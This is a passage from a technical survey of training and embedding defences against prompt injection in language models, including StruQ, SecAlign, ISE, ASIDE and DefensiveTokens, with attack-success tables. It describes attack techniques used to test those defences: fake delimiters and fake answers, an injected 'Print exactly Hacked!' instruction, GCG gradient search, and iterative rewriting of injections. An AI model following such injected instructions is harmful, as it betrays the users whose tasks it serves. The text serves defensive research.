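Each reserved token starts with the embedding of the ordinary token it replaces, which is the simplest case of subtoken-mean initialization. Chen and colleagues found that this initialization greatly affected the quality of the model's answers, because instruction tuning was not enough to learn an embedding from scratch.

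They trained the base versions of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on examples of which half were unchanged. A quarter had a second instruction, taken from another training example, at the end of the data section. The last quarter also had a fake answer and fake delimiters before the second instruction, to make the first task look finished. In every case, the correct answer responded only to the real instruction. Examples with no data section stayed unchanged. The injected instructions came from the same pool as the real ones, so the model couldn't recognize an injection by its subject or style.

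Chen and colleagues tested StruQ by putting "Print exactly Hacked!" at the end of the data in 208 examples. A fake answer with exact copies of the delimiters succeeded 96 per cent of the time against Llama without StruQ and never with it, because StruQ's filter removed the copies. The researchers also tested nine near-copies, including ones with capital letters, fewer hash marks, a typing error or a word of similar meaning. These succeeded 61 to 92 per cent of the time without StruQ and at most 1 per cent of the time with it.

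Chen and colleagues credit the reserved tokens for this resistance, but their own comparison indicates that the training contributed more. A model with ordinary text delimiters and the same filter and training also kept the best delimiter attack to a 1 per cent success rate. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, was 66.0 per cent, against 67.6 per cent with reserved tokens. In another experiment, they removed the filter and trained the model to reject any request with the wrong delimiters. The best attack then succeeded 70 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent against a model with no defence. Training on whole injected tasks protected the model better than training it to check its delimiters.

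Attacks that a computer optimizes for each prompt were much harder to stop. In one, another language model rewrites the injection over about 100 attempts. That attack succeeded 9 per cent of the time against StruQ's Llama model and 36 per cent against its Mistral model, down from 97 and 100 per cent. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the model's gradients to search for a string of characters that forces the answer the attacker wants. It still succeeded 58 and 56 per cent of the time, respectively. GCG needs access to the model's weights and about 256,000 queries for each prompt, so it is best seen as a worst case.

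StruQ barely changed AlpacaEval scores, with Llama gaining 0.4 points and Mistral losing 1.3. Performance fell more in the DRIP comparison and in the two-question test by Li, Yu and colleagues.

StruQ's training mix put every injection at the end of the data, which may have encouraged the position shortcut in that test. Wu and colleagues found another sign of this shortcut when they trained Llama 2 13B on similar data with special delimiters. The model resisted a plain injection 99 per cent of the time when it appeared at the end of the data, but only 68 per cent of the time when it appeared at both the beginning and the end.

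### Training against the injected answer

StruQ's training raises the probability of the right answer without directly penalizing the answer the attacker wants. *SecAlign* (2024) uses preference optimization to do both. For a prompt x that contains an injection, let y₊ be the answer to the real instruction and y₋ the answer to the injected one. Let π be the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy of it from before training. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of this kind, the loss is

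−log σ( β [ log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)) ] )

where σ is the logistic function and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls as y₊ becomes more likely relative to the frozen copy and y₋ less likely.

In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training on four chat models. They put instructions in the system message and data in the user message, so the models used their existing role tokens. The table shows the percentage of GCG attacks that succeeded.

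| Model | No defence | StruQ, small adapter | StruQ, all weights | SecAlign, small adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2 | 10.1 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| Falcon3 7B | 94.2 | 73.1 | 48.8 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.7 | 65.4 | 46.2 | 64.9 |

SecAlign nearly stopped the attack on the two Llama models but did no better than StruQ on the other two. A result from one model family may therefore not hold in another. On the newer version of AlpacaEval, SecAlign changed the win rate by between −3.3 and +0.5 points.

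*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) changes how the training examples are made. It inserts the instruction and data from a second, randomly chosen example at a random position in each example's data. Before this training, the model answers the two tasks separately. Its answer to the real task becomes y₊, and its answer to the injected task becomes y₋.

Placing injections at random positions makes a late sentence a less reliable sign of an attack. Training on the model's own answers keeps its writing style the same, so DPO doesn't also teach it to imitate another writer. The finished model needs no extra computation when it runs. But every injection still comes after the real instruction, so a model could learn to follow the first instruction it reads without using the role tokens.

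### A role vector for every token

Instructional segment embedding (ISE), the method of Wu and colleagues, gives each role its own vector and adds that vector to the embedding of every token in the role. If the token at position m has ID x and role h, the network receives

input(m) = E_token[x] + E_role[h]

The four roles are system, user, data and the model's own output. In a model with 4,096 numbers per embedding, a role table with one vector per role adds only 16,384 parameters. BERT, an older language model, used similar vectors to tell two pieces of text apart.

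Wu and colleagues trained the role table together with the rest of the network. They tested Llama 2 13B on four kinds of injection placed at the end of the data. When the training data contained no attacks, the model resisted 50.6 per cent of the injections with special delimiters alone and 66.4 per cent with role vectors added. When the training data included attacks, adding role vectors raised resistance from 99.2 to 99.8 per cent. The gain was larger for injections at both ends of the data, from 82.9 to 90.3 per cent.

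ISE had little effect on ordinary ability in these experiments, with AlpacaEval win rates within two points of those of the models without it. On larger datasets with Llama 3 8B, some win rates rose by up to 4.1 points. One ISE model accepted about 10 per cent more of a set of harmless requests than its counterpart without role vectors, while the other two accepted slightly fewer.

Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite an injection repeatedly until it worked. With ISE, resistance rose from 39.9 to 57.2 per cent on one training set, from 13.5 to 34.6 on another, and from 65.4 to 69.7 on a third that included attacks. Adaptive jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, still succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time with or without ISE. Wu and colleagues hadn't expected ISE to help there, since none of the training data covered such attacks.

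One result suggests that a role signal on every token is not enough unless special tokens also mark the boundaries. Wu and colleagues added role vectors to every token and trained without attacks. With ordinary text delimiters, the vectors left average resistance to 17 kinds of injection almost unchanged, at 24.5 per cent compared with 24.8 without them. With special delimiters, the vectors raised it from 24.8 to 51.0 per cent.

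### Turning the data by 90 degrees

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens instead of adding a vector to them. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings, and the method adds no parameters.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers. A 90-degree rotation turns (x₁, x₂) into (−x₂, x₁). If the word "delete" has the embedding (3, 1) in an instruction, it becomes (−1, 3) in data. Both versions have length √10, but they are at right angles, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. If "file" has the embedding (1, 2) in an instruction, it becomes (−2, 1) in data. The dot product of the two words is 5 before and after the rotation, so words in data keep their relations to one another.

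Suppose pretraining has produced a command detector with weights (2, 1). It gives "delete" a score of 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 in an instruction, but only 2 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 1 in data. To score rotated words as it scored the originals, the detector would need the weights (−1, 2), which would give the unrotated "delete" a score of −1. No single pair of weights gives every word the same score in both roles.

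In this small example, an added role vector is easier for the network to cancel than a rotation. If the vector for data is (1, 1), it raises the detector's score by 3 for every word, so the network can remove the effect by subtracting 3 whenever it detects the data role.

A real embedding has thousands of numbers, and ASIDE rotates them in pairs, turning (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) into (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …). With only two numbers, a word's rotated embedding could easily match another word's ordinary embedding, but this is far less likely with thousands. In a test of eight angles on Qwen3 8B, 90 degrees separated instructions from data best.

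Zverev and colleagues trained six base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on about 52,000 examples without attacks. They compared ASIDE with ISE and with a plain version that had special delimiters and a prompt explaining which part was data. On the separation score, also used in the DRIP comparison, ASIDE scored 12.3 to 44.1 points higher than the plain version.

| Model | Plain version | ISE | ASIDE |
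|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 68.5 | 81.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 62.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 41.9 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 | 34.7 | 71.4 |

ISE did no better than the plain version on any of these four models. This conflicts with the results of Wu and colleagues, and different measures don't fully explain the conflict. When Zverev and colleagues tested the same Llama 2 13B model on almost the same four injections at the end of the data, ISE raised resistance by 1.1 points, compared with nearly 16 in Wu and colleagues' tests. The training answers came from a different source and the delimiters were not identical, but a dependable method should work despite such differences.

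Across the six models, ASIDE reduced the average success rate of injections from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one benchmark and from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent on the set based on StruQ. On the StruQ-based set, the reduction varied widely between models. The success rate fell from 33.4 to 9.6 per cent on Mistral, but only from 43.3 to 41.3 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen3 8B it fell from 47.0 to 8.1 per cent, but the plain version's results varied so much across three runs (a standard deviation of 29.3 points) that the size of the reduction is uncertain.

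ASIDE's AlpacaEval win rates stayed within three points of the plain version's. The share of instructions that the model carries out fell from 70.3 to 63.0 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.0 to 25.3 per cent on Mistral, the model with the largest gain in separation. Zverev and colleagues attribute the Mistral result to a brittle measure. They tested fixed collections of attacks, not attacks optimized against each model, so these experiments don't show how ASIDE performs in the worst case.

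They also checked whether the network learned to undo the rotation. They measured the cosine similarity between the activations of ASIDE and the plain version at the last token (1 means identical directions). The similarity rose from near 0 to about 0.8 by layer 8, then fell to about 0.7. Between ISE and the plain version, it passed 0.9 by layer 9. The rotation therefore left a more lasting difference than the added vector, which fits the two-number example.

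### The same signal at every layer

A role vector added at the input can lose influence in later layers, because each layer adds its own output to a running vector for every token, and the original signal becomes a shrinking part of the total. Zverev and colleagues found some evidence of this in an ISE model. A linear classifier could separate instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly at the input, but in later layers its accuracy fell to about what it was for the plain version.

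Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, repeat the signal inside the network. Every layer has its own trainable vector for each role, and the model combines it with the token's activations there. If a is the activation vector that layer l is about to process for a token with role h, the simplest form is

a′ = a + E_l[h]

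Each layer has its own vector for each role, so training can fit the signal to what that layer does. With three roles, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, the vectors would add about 393,000 parameters, or about 0.005% of a model with 8 billion.

Kariyappa and Suh tested models with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters, using both supervised training and DPO. Gradient-based attacks succeeded 1.6 to 9.2 times less often than with earlier methods, with no significant loss of ordinary ability. An attack that had succeeded half the time would still succeed 31 per cent of the time after a 1.6-fold reduction, but only about 5 per cent of the time after a 9.2-fold reduction.

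### Five vectors in front of a frozen model

DefensiveTokens, the method of Chen and colleagues, are a form of prompt tuning. The developer puts five new tokens before the start-of-text marker and trains only their embeddings, on the same mix of clean and injected examples as StruQ. If t stands for the five embeddings and x for the rest of the prompt, training minimizes

−log p(y | t, x)

where y is the answer that the undefended model gives to the clean prompt. In a model with 4,096 numbers per embedding, this trains about 20,000 numbers and takes an hour on four graphics processors. An application that doesn't need the protection leaves the tokens out and gets exactly the original model.

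On the largest benchmark, with 31,000 handwritten injections, the average attack success rate across the four models was 0.24 per cent, about the same as for defences that retrain the network. On a benchmark of agents that call tools, the attack success rate fell about fivefold on average. On Qwen2.5, however, it fell only from 23.5 to 15.8 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for StruQ with all weights trained. AlpacaEval win rates changed by between −1.5 and +1.5 points.

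Chen and colleagues also let GCG use the trained embeddings when it searched for an attack. GCG's average success rate fell from 95.2 to 48.8 per cent. Based on their figures, the average is 28.8 per cent for StruQ with all weights trained, so the five vectors gave about two thirds as much protection against this attack as full training.

The trained embeddings are far larger than ordinary ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the absolute values of an embedding's numbers add up to 34 on average for ordinary tokens and 4,332 for DefensiveTokens. Chen and colleagues conclude that no token already in the vocabulary is likely to work as well.

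However, most of this size comes from the starting values. Each number was drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which gives an expected total of about 3,270 before training. Training then made the embeddings about a third larger. Large starting values seem to help. With one token on Llama 3.1 8B, a simple attack succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time when the embedding started from random values and 7.7 per cent when it started from the smaller embedding of a space. With 20 tokens, the attack's success rate fell to zero with either start, but starting from the space embedding lowered the win rate by about 3 points.

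DefensiveTokens don't mark roles. The same five vectors precede every prompt, so they contain no information about which words are instructions and which are data. The frozen model must get that information from cues it can already use, such as the headers, the order of the text or its wording. For simple injections, these models therefore seem to have had the information they needed without using it. However, the real instruction came first in every prompt, so the vectors may only strengthen a tendency to follow the earliest instruction.

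### A signal the model doesn't need

Putting a role signal on every token makes the signal easier to use, but the model can still learn to do without it. If the signal always agrees with the order and wording of the messages in training, the model can ignore it, as the toy classifier ignored the tag.

Wu and colleagues tested how much their finished models relied on the role vectors by giving the data the user's vector without changing the words. In the first of three models, resistance to a simple injection fell from 82.2 to 76.4 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent without ISE, so about two thirds of the gain survived. In the second, resistance fell from 77.9 to 71.6 per cent, compared with 61.5 per cent without ISE. The wrong vector removed the whole gain only in the third model, which was trained on attacks. In the first two models, much of the benefit seems to have come from some other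 change that ISE made during training.

ASIDE is the best counterevidence, because it improved the separation of instructions from data without any attacks in training. When Zverev and colleagues removed the rotation from an injected instruction's embeddings and changed nothing else, the model followed the instruction almost twice as often. The rotation may be harder to ignore because pretraining included no rotated embeddings, so the model has to learn to process them.

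That also suggests that the model may follow fewer instructions in rotated text partly because it understands such text less well. AlpacaEval is a weak check on this, since only 208 of its 805 examples have a data section. A better check would be to ask the model detailed questions about long rotated documents and compare its answers with those it gives for the plain versions.

Probes can't settle whether a role signal works either. In an ASIDE model, a classifier separates instructions from data perfectly at the input, but only because the software has just made the two different. *Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?* reports that probes can tell whether a model is carrying out the original task or an injected one, but this may not show what the model represents about who wrote each instruction.

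Training on swapped examples like those of Wang and colleagues would make the role more necessary for choosing the right response. StruQ and its successors do part of this by drawing real and injected instructions from the same pool, but they would also need to put the data before the instruction in some examples. Developers could combine this kind of training with any of the signals above.

### Use in released models

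Some commercial models use hierarchy training. Chen and colleagues report in the StruQ paper that OpenAI used its instruction hierarchy in GPT-4o mini, and they later listed GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as other models trained this way. This training is easy to deploy because the finished model still takes an ordinary sequence of tokens.

Role vectors and rotations require more changes, because the software has to send a role number with every token and every program that runs the model has to apply it correctly. A mistake would cause a new kind of template mismatch that doesn't show in the rendered text. DefensiveTokens avoid this problem, since a server can process requests with and without them in the same batch.

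Conversations also need more than the two roles that ASIDE tested. Zverev and colleagues suggest using additional rotations for other roles but leave this to later work. They trained and tested on single exchanges, as Wu and colleagues mostly did. Wu's ISE model trained on attacks scored 7.48 out of 10 on single-turn questions and 5.4 on longer conversations, though the version without ISE dropped further, from 7.30 to 4.61.

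All these methods require software to separate trusted text from untrusted text. An email program can label every incoming message as data. But in a chat window, a user may paste an email into the same box as a question, and according to the StruQ paper, users probably wouldn't want to mark which part is which. Without those marks, the software would label the whole message as the user's, including any instruction hidden in the email.
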